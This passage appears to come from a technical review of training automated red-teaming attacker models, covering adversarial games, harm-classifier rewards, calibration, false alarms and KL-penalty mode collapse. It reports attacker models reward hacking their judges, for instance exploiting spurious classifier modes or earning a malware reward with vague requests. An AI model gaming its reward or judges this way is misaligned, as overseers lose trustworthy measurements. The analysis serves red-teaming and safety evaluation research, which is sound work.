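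The game could still achieve coverage even though it doesn't follow the likelihood gradient. An attacker that neglects B has not reached the optimum, and would keep moving toward it given exact averages and an ideal discriminator. But the game is slower than likelihood training. In the version with one parameter per region, it takes roughly 3,000 times as many steps of the same size to raise B's share of prompts from one in a million to one in a thousand.

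The Jensen–Shannon divergence also penalizes omissions only lightly. If an attacker copies the target but leaves out B, its divergence is only 0.084, although B makes up 22% of the target. If it leaves out C instead, the divergence is 0.002. A training run that stops slightly short of the optimum could therefore have dropped a small region altogether with little effect on V.

### Why the game may not reach its optimum

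The convergence proof depends on the quantity to be minimized being a convex function of the probabilities p_g(x), which means it has no local minima where training could get stuck. Real training adjusts the parameters of a neural network instead, and the quantity is not a convex function of those parameters.

Goodfellow's 2014 paper points out that the generator should lower V as measured against the best discriminator, but each step lowers V against the current one. V against the current discriminator is only a lower bound on V against the best one, and pushing it down may only make the bound looser. The two networks could therefore keep reacting to each other without settling. Goodfellow's tutorial illustrates this with the game V(x, y) = xy, in which one player changes x to lower V and the other changes y to raise it. If both players follow their gradients in infinitely small steps, they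 circle the equilibrium at x = y = 0 forever. If they take larger simultaneous steps, they spiral away from it.

Later research has only partly closed the gap between theory and practice. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) reviews a proof by Nagarajan and Kolter that, under several assumptions, a game that starts near its equilibrium converges to it exponentially fast. Nowozin and colleagues prove a similar local result for their games. But the review also cites experiments by Farnia and Ozdaglar in which adversarial networks failed to reach an equilibrium. Local guarantees are of little use for an attacker that starts from ordinary text and has to find regions it almost never visits.

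The order of the two optimizations is another difficulty. The generator's optimum is p_g = p* when it is optimized against the discriminator's best response, but against a fixed discriminator it should produce only the output with the highest D(x). Alternating or simultaneous updates don't clearly favor either behavior, which Goodfellow's tutorial suggests as a cause of mode collapse. The tutorial reproduces an experiment by Metz and colleagues in which the target consisted of several separate clusters of points. The generator produced one cluster at a time and switched to another whenever the discriminator had learned to reject the current one.

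By the coverage standards set out earlier, this generator would do well over a whole run but badly at any single moment. It switches between clusters only because the discriminator keeps changing. A fixed harm classifier doesn't change, so it wouldn't cause an attacker to switch in this way. Metz and colleagues reduced the problem by including the discriminator's next few learning steps in the generator's update, and the generator then covered all the clusters.

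### Does forward KL prevent mode dropping?

Goodfellow reports in the tutorial that adversarial networks trained with maximum likelihood "still select a small number of modes", even though maximum likelihood corresponds to forward KL, which heavily penalizes omissions. He adds that adversarial networks often produce fewer modes than they have the capacity for. Reverse KL would not favor that either, because it favors covering as many of the target's modes as the generator can represent. He therefore attributes the missing modes to a defect in the training procedure, not to the choice of divergence.

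His evidence for the first point is a set of sample images from *f-GAN*. Nowozin and colleagues trained generators on 168,103 photographs of classrooms, using the original game, forward KL and a third divergence. They found the results equally realistic but did not count modes, so the report of mode dropping is based on looking at the images.

Nowozin and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits gives some evidence that forward KL helps. They estimated the average log-likelihood of held-out digits at 416 nats for the forward KL generator, 319 for reverse KL and 305 for the original game. A generator that dropped whole kinds of digit should do badly on this measure. But the estimates varied by up to 50 nats between repetitions, and the estimation method is known to be unreliable for images of this size. They call the results "not entirely conclusive".

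The choice of divergence matters when the generator is too simple to match the target. In one experiment, the best fit of a single bell curve to a mixture of bell curves had a standard deviation of 1.83 under forward KL and 1.63 under reverse KL. The forward KL curve was wider because it had to cover more of the mixture. A large language model has much more capacity than a bell curve, so this is probably not the main obstacle for an attacker, and the variance of the density ratio is a more likely one. Even an enormous penalty for missing a region can have no effect if the generator never samples there.

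### Discriminators with limited capacity

All of this assumes that the discriminator can detect what is missing. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) show in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a discriminator of limited size may fail to. They prove that there is a distribution with only about k/ε² different outputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, on which every discriminator with k parameters has an average score within ε of its average score on the target.

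Suppose the generator only repeats, at random, a fixed set of samples drawn from the target. Discriminators with k parameters can differ from one another in a limited number of ways, so if the set is large enough, each one's average output on it is close to its average on the target. More training data doesn't help the discriminator tell the two apart, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size.

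This result is less worrying for red-teaming than it sounds. With a billion parameters and ε = 0.1, k/ε² is 10^11. A random sample of 10^11 prompts from p* would contain every region of the example in almost exactly the right proportion. It would lack most individual prompts, but a developer who has trained a model to refuse many prompts from a region may not need the rest. Arora and colleagues also prove only that such a generator exists, not that training produces it, although they cite follow-up experiments that found low diversity in practice.

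The tolerance ε is a greater concern. An attacker that copies p* but omits C differs from the target in only 0.56% of its probability. Even an ideal discriminator, shown equal numbers of prompts from each, would identify the source correctly only 50.3% of the time. Real discriminators make errors much larger than this, so they could easily miss the omission and give the attacker no signal to correct it.

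Arora and colleagues also prove that an approximate equilibrium exists if the generator can be a large enough mixture of smaller generators. In this equilibrium the discriminator does no better than guessing, but their capacity result shows that the generator may still not match the target. When they trained small mixtures, some components tended to collapse, so the researchers had to add a term to keep the component weights from becoming too unequal.

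### Later work on noise-contrastive estimation

Noise-contrastive estimation trains only the classifier, so it avoids the instability of adversarial training. Its main weakness was a poorly chosen noise distribution, and later work has made real progress on this.

One remedy is to use more noise samples per real example, as Gutmann and Hyvärinen do in their 2012 paper. For normalized models, as that number grows, the estimate becomes as accurate as maximum likelihood in the limit, whatever valid noise distribution one chooses. If the noise matches the data, one noise sample per example gives twice the error variance of maximum likelihood, and ten give 1.1 times. These results describe the final estimate when there are a great many examples, and don't show how long training takes to reach it.

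Yu, Zhang and colleagues deal with the path of training in *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood*. They start from a problem that researchers call the density chasm. When the target and the noise are more than a few tens of nats apart in KL divergence, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly and still estimate the density ratio badly. Their remedy is to multiply the weight of the noise by a constant, M. The factor in brackets in the gradient of V then becomes

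M/(M + p_m(x)/p_n(x)).

As M grows, this approaches 1 for every x, and the gradient approaches the likelihood gradient.

How much this helps depends on the gap between the noise and the target. If the base model p_0 serves as noise for the target p*, and the fitted model is already close to the target, region A is about 59 times as common under the model as under the noise. Raising M from 1 to 100 then increases the factor from 0.017 to 0.63. With random tokens as noise, the same change would increase it only from 10^−74 to 10^−72. For wide gaps, Yu and colleagues also use an earlier technique that places intermediate distributions between the noise and the target and estimates the ratio between each neighboring pair, so that each step is small enough for the classifier to learn from.

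A very large M can make the gradient estimate noisy, because it is computed from a finite number of samples, n. The squared error from using a finite M falls in proportion to 1/M², but the variance can grow in proportion to M²/n. Yu and colleagues calculate that the best M is at most a modest multiple of the square root of n, and in their experiments performance got worse when M was too small or too large.

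They tested the method mainly on images. In one experiment, they used it to learn a reward for training a fast image generator on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Raising M from 1 to 100 improved the FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, from 2.69 to 2.23 (lower is better). Recall, which estimates the share of real images that fall within the generator's range and so comes closer to measuring coverage, rose only from 0.585 to 0.599. On the smaller images of CIFAR-10, FID improved from 3.93 to 2.99 and recall from 0.623 to 0.638. The method thus improved the overall match much more than the range of images.

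Yu and colleagues leave language models to future work. For a red-teaming attacker, the need for samples from p* is a more basic obstacle than the discreteness of text, because the first term of V is an average over those samples. A larger M changes the weight of the noise, and intermediate distributions make the noise easier to learn from, but neither removes the need for samples from p*.

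## What a harm classifier tells the attacker

A red-teaming developer has no samples from p* but does have a harm classifier. Like a discriminator, it maps text to a number between 0 and 1, which a generator learns to increase. But a discriminator's output depends on how the target compares with what the generator currently writes. A harm classifier scores the tested model's responses, and that score doesn't depend on how often the attacker writes the prompt.

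### A frozen discriminator

Suppose training has pushed the attacker toward region A of the example, and it has almost stopped writing prompts from regions C and D. The table compares the harm score with the output of the best possible discriminator, p*(x)/(p*(x) + p_g(x)).

| Region | Share of target | Share of attacker's prompts | Discriminator's output | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58.7% | 90% | 0.39 | 0.95 |
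| B | 22.2% | 9.89% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.6% | 0.01% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| D | 18.5% | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The discriminator's output is lowest for A, which the attacker writes too often, and highest for D, which it has almost stopped writing. The harm score is highest for A and lowest for D. If the attacker wrote nothing but A, the discriminator's output for A would fall to 0.37, but A's harm score would still be 0.95.

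At the first training step, when the attacker is still a copy of the base model, the harm score ranks prompts in the same order as the best discriminator. Substituting p_g(x) = p_0(x) and p*(x) = p_0(x)h(x)/Z into the discriminator's formula gives h(x)/(h(x) + Z), which increases with h(x). As long as the tested model stays the same, training on the harm score is therefore like playing the adversarial game against a discriminator that stopped learning at that step, which makes mode collapse more likely.

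### Bayes' rule in place of examples

A frozen score can still contain everything the attacker needs. Suppose that h(x) is exactly the probability that the tested model responds harmfully to x. The base model writes x with probability p_0(x), and Z, the average harm score of its prompts, is the probability that one of them gets a harmful response. Bayes' rule then gives

P(x | harm) = P(x) P(harm | x)/P(harm) = p_0(x)h(x)/Z.

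This is p*, so the base model and the classifier together define the target without any sample from it. They also provide what a discriminator would have to learn, the density ratio:

p*(x)/p_g(x) = p_0(x)h(x)/(Z p_g(x)).

A developer can calculate or estimate every term on the right-hand side. Both language models assign a probability to any text, and the average harm score of 10,000 base-model prompts estimates Z with a standard error of about 7%. For region D in the table, the ratio is 0.005 × 0.60/(0.0162 × 0.001), so the attacker writes these prompts too rarely by a factor of about 185.

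The likelihood gradient can take a similar form:

E_{p*}[∇ log p_g(x)] = (1/Z) E_{p_0}[h(x) ∇ log p_g(x)].

Apart from the constant 1/Z, this is the policy gradient with prompts drawn from the base model instead of the attacker. The two gradients point in the same direction at the first step, when the attacker is the base model, and generally differ after that. A developer could follow the likelihood gradient throughout by drawing every training prompt from the base model. But obtaining 1,536 samples from p* this way would take about 95,000 prompts, and only eight or nine of the samples would come from C. If one base-model prompt in a million got a harmful response, it would take about 1.5 billion prompts. Bayes' rule removes the need for examples in principle, but the developer then has to search for harmful prompts, and the search gets longer as the tested model gets safer.

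Noise-contrastive estimation also recovers a target distribution from a known noise density and a classifier's estimate of the ratio between the two. Here the base model serves as the noise, and the ratio is h(x)/Z. In noise-contrastive estimation, the classifier separates target samples from noise samples, so the ratio comes from the odds, D(x)/(1 − D(x)). A harm classifier instead separates harmful from harmless cases within the base model's own output, so the ratio is proportional to h(x). Since h(x) can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1/Z. In the example, no prompt can be more than 62 times as common in the target as in the base model.

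The more important difference is that noise-contrastive estimation trains its classifier on samples from the target distribution, while a harm classifier learns from responses that people or other models have labeled. The harm classifier therefore still needs examples of harm, but not of the prompts that cause it. This is an advantage because dangerous instructions look much the same whichever prompt produced them, so a classifier may recognize the success of an attack that nobody has seen before.

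*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible case. The researchers trained classifiers to recognize obviously false statements, using 20,000 statements that an early version of GPT-3 had generated and people had labeled. Their attacker then learned to write about American party politics, although none of the training statements labeled false mentioned Republicans and only one mentioned Democrats. The classifiers flagged 74% of the tested model's completions of the attacker's prompts as false, compared with 30% of its ordinary statements. Casper and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had generalized to a new topic. But the classifiers may have been wrongly flagging statements about that topic, since they recognized only 44% of the obviously false sentences in validation data, and the 74% figure is based on their own labels.

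### Calibration

Bayes' rule requires h(x) to be correct for each prompt. Calibration is a weaker property: a classifier is calibrated if 90% of the items it scores at 0.9 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. In the example, a classifier that scored every base-model prompt at 0.0162 would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because the resulting target would be the base model itself. Calibration guarantees the right total weight for all prompts with a given score, but not for each region.

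A classifier's calibration also depends on how common harm is in the material it scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the standard correction, which multiplies the odds of each score by the factor by which the overall odds of harm have changed. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the items are harmful, but only 1.6% of base-model prompts are. After correction, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 0.13, and a score of 0.5 to a probability of 0.016. The correction therefore reduces the weight of a prompt with a score of 0.5 from more than half that of a prompt with a score of 0.9 to about an eighth.

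This correction assumes that harmful and harmless items each still look like their counterparts in the test set. An attacker that writes unusual prompts breaks this assumption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* also cites a finding by Li and Yang that as few as 50 labeled examples from the new distribution can restore most of the lost calibration. But at a harm rate of 1.6%, 50 random examples would include fewer than one harmful example on average, so a developer would have to label many more or select examples by score.

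Measured calibration varies widely. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and found all six overconfident. Rescaling each model's log-odds by a single constant reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that two guard models (classifiers built to screen other models' input or output), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, were among the best at classifying but gave less reliable probabilities. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), the confidence of a guard that outputs only a label differed from its accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on average. A guard that reasons before its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so its harm score gives little more information than a yes or no.

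Calibration also assumes that people can tell which responses are harmful. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) had two raters label 240 responses and settle their disagreements, and they still classed 108 as ambiguous or partial. On the other 132, GPT-4o agreed with the raters 103 times and Llama-Guard, another guard model, 102 times. The sample was chosen to include many responses on which automatic judges disagreed, so ordinary responses are probably clearer. But when two careful readers can't classify a response, it is unclear what event h(x) is the probability of.

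### Training a discriminator on known prompts

A developer could replace the fixed score with a discriminator trained to tell known harmful prompts from the attacker's. Its output would fall wherever the attacker wrote too many prompts, as in the original adversarial game. But the attacker would now be trained to match the distribution of the collected prompts, q(x). The best discriminator is q(x)/(q(x) + p_g(x)), and the game has its optimum at p_g = q. If the collection contains nothing from D, the discriminator's output there is zero, even for prompts that reliably break the tested model. Training against it would therefore lead the attacker to stop writing prompts that are new.

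A random sample of 3,000 prompts from p* would contain about 17 from C, which might be enough, but real collections are not random samples from p*. Lee and colleagues tested an attacker trained only by maximum likelihood on 3,003 toxic prompts from two public datasets. Its prompts were varied, but just 0.17% of them got a toxic response from Llama-2-7b-chat. Part of the reason is that the attacker was GPT-2, a small model that imitated the known prompts poorly. When they gave GPT-2 five of the known prompts at a time as examples, 8.13% of its new prompts succeeded. Still, the known prompts are mostly plain harmful requests, most of which a safety-trained model refuses. A discriminator trained on such a collection would lead the attacker toward prompts that people expect to be harmful, and these have a different distribution from the prompts that break a particular model.

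### Small error rates and rare harm

The harm classifier doesn't have this restriction, but when real harm is rare, even a small error rate on harmless prompts can make them a large share of the target. Suppose that 1.6% of base-model prompts get a harmful response, and that the classifier flags 90% of these (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Out of 100,000 base-model prompts, it flags 1,440 harmful ones and 984 harmless ones. If an attacker sampled the flagged prompts perfectly, in the base model's proportions, 41% of its attempts would be false alarms.

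The next table shows the share of false alarms for other values, always with a recall of 90%.

| Harmful share of base-model prompts | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 41% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 92% |

The same classifier becomes a much worse guide as the tested model becomes safer, because real harm gets rarer while the harmless prompts it can wrongly flag remain plentiful.

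These assumptions are not pessimistic. Casper and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect toxic sentences from GPT-2-xl, fewer than 1% of which were toxic. The classifiers were right on 76% of the toxic sentences and more than 99% of the others. If 1% of the sentences were toxic and the classifiers wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, 57% of the flagged sentences would be false alarms. In Hu's tests, GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% of benign items and missed 24.9% of harmful ones. If 1.6% of items were harmful, 82% of its flags would be false alarms. It probably flags a smaller share of ordinary benign prompts, since some of the benign test items come from a benchmark designed to provoke excessive caution.

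Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it can also greatly reduce recall. The reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. Nearly all its scores were at the extremes, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold.

### When false alarms become the reward

So far the attacker has encountered false alarms only as often as the base model produces them. An attacker trained to increase its score can encounter them far more often, because training will move it toward a region of false alarms if that region is easier to reach than real harm.

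Lee and colleagues found that a hate-speech classifier scored refusals as harmful when they used it as the reward in attacks on Llama-2-7b-chat. In the four examples they publish, the tested model refuses and names the harm it won't help with. The hate-speech classifier gave these refusals scores of 0.72 to 0.96, while Llama-Guard gave them 0.02 or less. Two other training methods exploited the same weakness. Lee and colleagues therefore switched to Llama-Guard for all safety-trained models, but they also used it to measure the final success rates, so those rates can't reveal Llama-Guard's errors.

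The judge in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, made a similar mistake. It flagged 43 of 314 responses that people had rated safe. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless related material, such as advice on prevention.

The base-model factor in p_0(x)h(x)/Z protects against some false alarms. Lee and colleagues warn that if the toxicity term dominates, the attacker will probably exploit "potentially spurious modes of the toxicity classifier" with prompts that the base model considers very unlikely. Gibberish that scores high has little weight in p*, because the base model rarely writes it. But the factor doesn't reduce the weight of a false alarm on a fluent request that the tested model politely refuses.

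High accuracy on a validation set doesn't guarantee a good reward either. For comparison, Casper and colleagues also trained classifiers on CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims. In validation, these classifiers correctly labeled 78% of true sentences and 75% of false ones, while their other classifiers correctly labeled only 44% of false ones. An attacker trained with the CREAK classifiers elicited completions that were classified as false 95% of the time, but the completions showed no apparent tendency to be false. Most were toxic or violent text that made no factual claim. CREAK has only two labels, so its classifiers weren't trained to handle such text. The other classifiers had a third label, "neither", and were trained on the tested model's own output.

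*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026) reports reward hacking in its pilot experiments, where the reward came from fixed rules instead of a learned classifier. One attacker was meant to elicit malware, but the detector checked only whether the response contained code. The attacker learned that a vague request for a security script was enough to earn the reward.

In the main experiments, the attacker trained on 15 goals at once, and a language model judged each response against five yes-or-no questions written for the goal. The researchers found no significant reward hacking there. They credit the detailed instructions and varied rewards, but they changed several things together, so the cause is uncertain. The attackers had learned more than how to exploit one judge, because they also beat the untrained model on new goals, where success was measured by rule-based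 detectors that had played no part in the reward. The success rate was 29% for the attacker that did best in validation and 38% for another, compared with 21% for the untrained model.

Audits of harm judges suggest that false alarms are common in attack results. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful after five kinds of attack on four open models. They found only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful, even though they counted partial compliance as harm. On a balanced subset, four other judges were on average only slightly better than chance. This subset is unusually difficult because every response in it had already triggered one judge. Judges do much better on ordinary material, but an attacker trained on a judge learns to elicit flagged responses like these.

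Some results also suggest that attacks exploit judges' errors. On responses that an ordinary optimization attack drew from Llama-3.1-8B, one judge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one 64% of the time. When the attack used a judge's feedback, this fell to 48%, slightly worse than guessing. Another attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that many harmless responses would produce about ten false positives. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest after.

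A second classifier can catch some of these errors, as Llama Guard did for Lee and colleagues. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) used a second judge to check 400 responses from a safety-trained model. It agreed with Llama Guard on 90% of them, but disagreed on 26 of the 62 that Llama Guard had flagged as unsafe. Either judge could be wrong, and they may share mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy fell from 59% to 30% on the responses that all the other judges got wrong.

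### Harm that scores near zero

Developers can find the classifier's false alarms by reading the attacker's successful prompts. Misses are harder to notice. If the classifier's scores are near zero in some region of harmful prompts, the attacker gets almost no reward for exploring it, and those prompts never appear among the successes.

How much coverage suffers depends on which prompts the classifier misses. If a classifier with 90% recall misses one prompt in ten in every region, the flagged prompts still represent each region in the right proportion. But if the missed 10% is all one region, even an attacker that matches the flagged distribution exactly has no coverage there. Recall is the same in both cases. In the example, C makes up 0.6% of the target, so a classifier that missed all of C and nothing else would have a recall of 99.4%.

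Real classifiers' misses tend to cluster. Hu found that several dedicated guard models missed more harmful items outside the categories their documentation covers. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, many malware attacks that appeared to fail had produced code that the detector's rules didn't recognize. The rules had trouble with Python and didn't cover the PowerShell language at all. An attacker trained on such a detector would get no reward for eliciting malware in PowerShell.

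*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in the reward model, the classifier-like model whose scores train the tested model to behave well. ARES looks for joint failures, in which the tested model gives a harmful response and the reward model scores it highly. An attacker trained on that reward model would learn to avoid these cases, because they would count as unsuccessful attacks. ARES can find them because a separate language model judges the responses.

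Liang and colleagues then retrained the reward model on the failures they had found, and used it to retrain the tested model. On a benchmark of adversarial instructions, the reward model's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. The share of attacks that exposed a vulnerability fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues do not break these two rates down by type of failure, so the number of joint failures is unknown. This shows that developers can repair a classifier's blind spots once something else has revealed them. But the 4.3% includes only vulnerabilities that the separate judge recognizes, and the researchers acknowledge that the judge's blind spots limit the whole method.

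Three human annotators checked the judge on 100 responses and agreed with every "safe" verdict. This is encouraging, but even if all 100 verdicts had been "safe", the result would be compatible with an error rate of about 3%. Most audits provide less evidence than this about misses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labelers saw only flagged responses, because labeling the rest would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. The cost is a real obstacle because misses are rare. With a harm rate of 1.6%, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, only about one unflagged response in 610 is harmful. A developer who read 100 of them at random would have an 85% chance of finding no harmful ones.

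## Training the attacker to maximize the harm score

An attacker trained on a perfect harm classifier, with no false alarms and no misses, could still cover very little of the space of harmful prompts. The distribution of prompts with the highest possible score may itself be narrow, in which case successful training would narrow the attacker. Or training may drift into a narrow distribution even though a broader one would score just as well. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) make a similar distinction between aiming at the wrong distribution and failing to reach the right one.

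### One prompt is enough

The expected harm score is the sum of p_g(x)h(x) over all prompts. With the tested model fixed, h(x) is constant for each prompt, so the objective is linear in p_g. Moving 1% of the attacker's output from one prompt to another changes the objective by 1% of the difference between their scores, whatever else the attacker writes. If one prompt scores higher than all others, the attacker maximizes the objective by writing only that prompt. If several prompts tie for the highest score, writing any one of them or any mixture of them is optimal.

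In the running example, the best attacker writes only prompts from region A and scores 0.95. If it wrote 1% of its prompts from B instead, its average score would fall by 0.0005, and if it wrote them from D, the average would fall by 0.0035. An attacker that matched p* exactly would score 0.87. Coverage would lower the score only a little here, but even a tiny difference in score determines the optimum, so a single prompt that scored 0.9501 would displace a thousand others that scored 0.9500.

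Korbak and colleagues point out that better exploration doesn't change this optimum. Although sampling uniformly from all possible texts during training might find the best prompt sooner, the best policy would still be to write only that prompt. That policy suits an adversary who needs one working attack, but a developer who wants to find the other weaknesses needs a different objective.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

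The usual addition is the penalty for moving away from the base model. With its strength written as β (λ in the earlier formula), the objective is

J(p_g) = E_{p_g}[h(x)] − β KL(p_g||p_0).

Both terms are averages over the attacker's prompts. Writing h(x) as β log exp(h(x)/β) lets us combine them into one logarithm:

J(p_g) = −β E_{p_g}[log(p_g(x)/(p_0(x)exp(h(x)/β)))].

The product p_0(x)exp(h(x)/β) becomes a probability distribution once we divide it by its sum over all prompts, Z. Call this distribution p_β:

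p_β(x) = p_0(x)exp(h(x)/β)/Z.

Then

J(p_g) = β log Z − β KL(p_g||p_β).

The attacker's parameters affect only the last term, which is zero when p_g = p_β and negative otherwise, so p_β is the unique optimum. Training with this penalty therefore minimizes a reverse KL divergence with p_β as its target.

The table gives p_β for the example at three penalty strengths, next to p*.

| Region | p* | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
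|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58.7% | 44.4% | 86.9% | 99.7% |
| B | 22.2% | 13.8% | 12.8% | 0.3% |
| C | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.007% |
| D | 18.5% | 3.9% | 0.04% | 3 × 10^−14 % |
| E (harmless) | 0% | 37.6% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

With β = 0.2, the attacker under-samples D by a factor of only about 5, but more than a third of its prompts are harmless and its average harm score is 0.57. With β = 0.05, the average score is 0.94, which looks much better in a report of success rates, but almost none of the prompts come from D. With β = 0.01, a perfectly trained attacker would in practice never write a prompt from D, although such prompts succeed 60% of the time.

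No value of β makes p_β equal to p*. Korbak and colleagues describe p_β as a Bayesian update with the base model as the prior and exp(h(x)/β) as the evidence. The target p* is an update of the same prior with h(x), the probability of harm, as the evidence. B's score is 1.5 times D's, so p* multiplies the base model's ratio of B's prompts to D's by 1.5. At β = 0.05, p_β multiplies that ratio by about 400.

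The exponential distorts the attacker's distribution much less when every prompt either always succeeds or always fails. All successful prompts then have a score of 1, so p_β multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and preserves their proportions. A weak penalty would bring the attacker very close to p*, the base model conditioned on harm. For example, if regions A to D all had a score of 1, only 0.2% of the attacker's prompts would be harmless at β = 0.1. A yes-or-no verdict from the classifier doesn't guarantee equal scores, because when the tested model answers partly at random, each prompt still has its own success rate.

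### When collapse is the correct solution

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what an attacker's distribution, or that of any other generator, would look like if training reached the optimum perfectly. They compare two outputs, so that Z cancels:

log(p_β(x_1)/p_β(x_2)) = log(p_0(x_1)/p_0(x_2)) + (h(x_1) − h(x_2))/β.

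If the base model writes two outputs equally often, a reward difference of 0.1 with β = 0.001, reportedly a commonly used value, makes the higher-scoring output about 10^43 times as probable. A generator that almost always produces that output is therefore optimizing its objective correctly, so developers can't fix this with more computing power or a better optimizer.

If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the ratio is the same as in the base model for every β. Regions B and C both score 0.90, and B is 40 times as common as C in the base model, so it is also 40 times as common in each column of the table. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make prompts from C more common relative to B, though many developers would expect it to.

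When the rarer output scores higher, β determines which of the two is more common at the optimum. D is 50 times as common as C in the base model but scores 0.3 lower. They are equally common in p_β when β = 0.3/log 50, or about 0.077, and D is more common only when β is larger than that.

The preserved imbalance is a fault if the developer wants all harmful regions to have equal shares. But p* keeps the same ratio of 40 between B and C, so if p* is the target, equal rewards are harmless, and the problem is how steeply p_β increases the share of prompts with slightly higher scores.

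### A forward KL penalty

Since forward KL penalizes omissions, one might hope to prevent collapse by replacing KL(p_g||p_0) with KL(p_0||p_g). GX-Chen and colleagues show that this gives a different optimum, which need not be any broader. Setting the derivative of the new objective with respect to each probability equal to a constant, Λ, gives h(x) + βp_0(x)/p_g(x) = Λ, and so

p_g(x) = βp_0(x)/(Λ − h(x)),

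where Λ is slightly larger than the highest score and makes the probabilities sum to one.

In the example with β = 0.05, the forward penalty gives A 94.4% of the probability, B 0.4%, C 0.01%, D 0.07% and harmless prompts 5.2%. B's share is about a thirtieth of what it is under the reverse penalty. The forward penalty keeps some probability wherever the base model has some, but most of the probability outside A is on harmless prompts.

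The gradient explains why:

∇J = E_{p_g}[h(x) ∇ log p_g(x)] + β E_{p_0}[∇ log p_g(x)].

The second term is a likelihood gradient on samples from the base model, so it pulls the attacker toward ordinary text. The search for harmful prompts still depends on the first term, and therefore on what the attacker already writes. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward, the combined gradient is not the forward KL gradient toward any fixed distribution. Following the true forward KL gradient toward p_β would mean maximum likelihood training on samples from p_β, which the developer doesn't have.

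Some developers may be using the forward penalty without intending to. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each output with the average of its group, as in Tava's experiment. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work by Tang and Munos suggesting that GRPO's standard estimate of the penalty may produce the gradient of forward KL, although its designers meant to use reverse KL.

### Correcting the reward

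GX-Chen and colleagues also propose a change to the reward that makes the optimum broader. They choose a threshold for good outputs and an anchor, z, the good output that the base model writes most often. Outputs below the threshold keep their reward. Every output x above it gets

h(z) + β(log p_0(z) − log p_0(x)).

Substituting this into p_0(x)exp(reward/β) cancels p_0(x) and leaves p_0(z)exp(h(z)/β), which is the same for every good output. If each region in the example were a single prompt, a threshold of 0.5 and β = 0.05 would raise C's reward from 0.90 to 1.18 and D's from 0.60 to 0.98. The optimum would then give A, B, C and D a probability of 25% each.

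Real regions contain many prompts, and the correction gives equal probability to each prompt rather than each region. Its target is therefore the uniform distribution over harmful prompts. That distribution exists only if prompt length is limited, and even then it consists mostly of long gibberish. The correction also applies only to prompts in the current training batch, so it can raise the probability of a rare kind of prompt only after the attacker has written one.

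The experiments don't involve red-teaming. In the simplest one, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correctly formatted. All but one of the runs with ordinary rewards ended up producing only one of the numbers. With the corrected reward, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

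This is good evidence for the correction, but the theory of the optimum doesn't fully explain the collapse. Both answers had the same reward, so the optimum should have kept the base model's ratio between them. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which was more likely under the base model, but apparently some settled on 2. An optimum that keeps the base model's ratio can't produce both results, so something in the training process must have contributed.

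The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks. In open-ended question answering, the correction raised the average number of distinct kinds of answer from 4.0 with GRPO to 4.1 or 4.6, depending on the type of penalty. The spread of the answers' embeddings didn't improve. In two drug-design tasks, the correction produced somewhat more high-scoring molecules, but they weren't consistently more varied in structure.

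### Does training favor what is already frequent?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that, over the course of training, maximizing expected reward amplifies whatever the model already produces often. They conclude that collapse is inevitable even when all the good outcomes have the same reward.

Their model has a finite list of outcomes. Each outcome i has one parameter, z_i, and its probability p_i is proportional to exp(z_i). Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. The advantage of an outcome, a_i, is its reward minus the current average reward. The gradient for z_i is then p_i a_i, where the factor p_i appears because training sees each outcome as often as the model produces it. Since log(p_i/p_j) = z_i − z_j, the ratio between two outcomes changes at the rate

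d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

Sinha and colleagues' equation is correct, but their conclusion is too strong. They conclude that an outcome with a small lead receives larger updates, which increase its lead, so the ratio grows exponentially.

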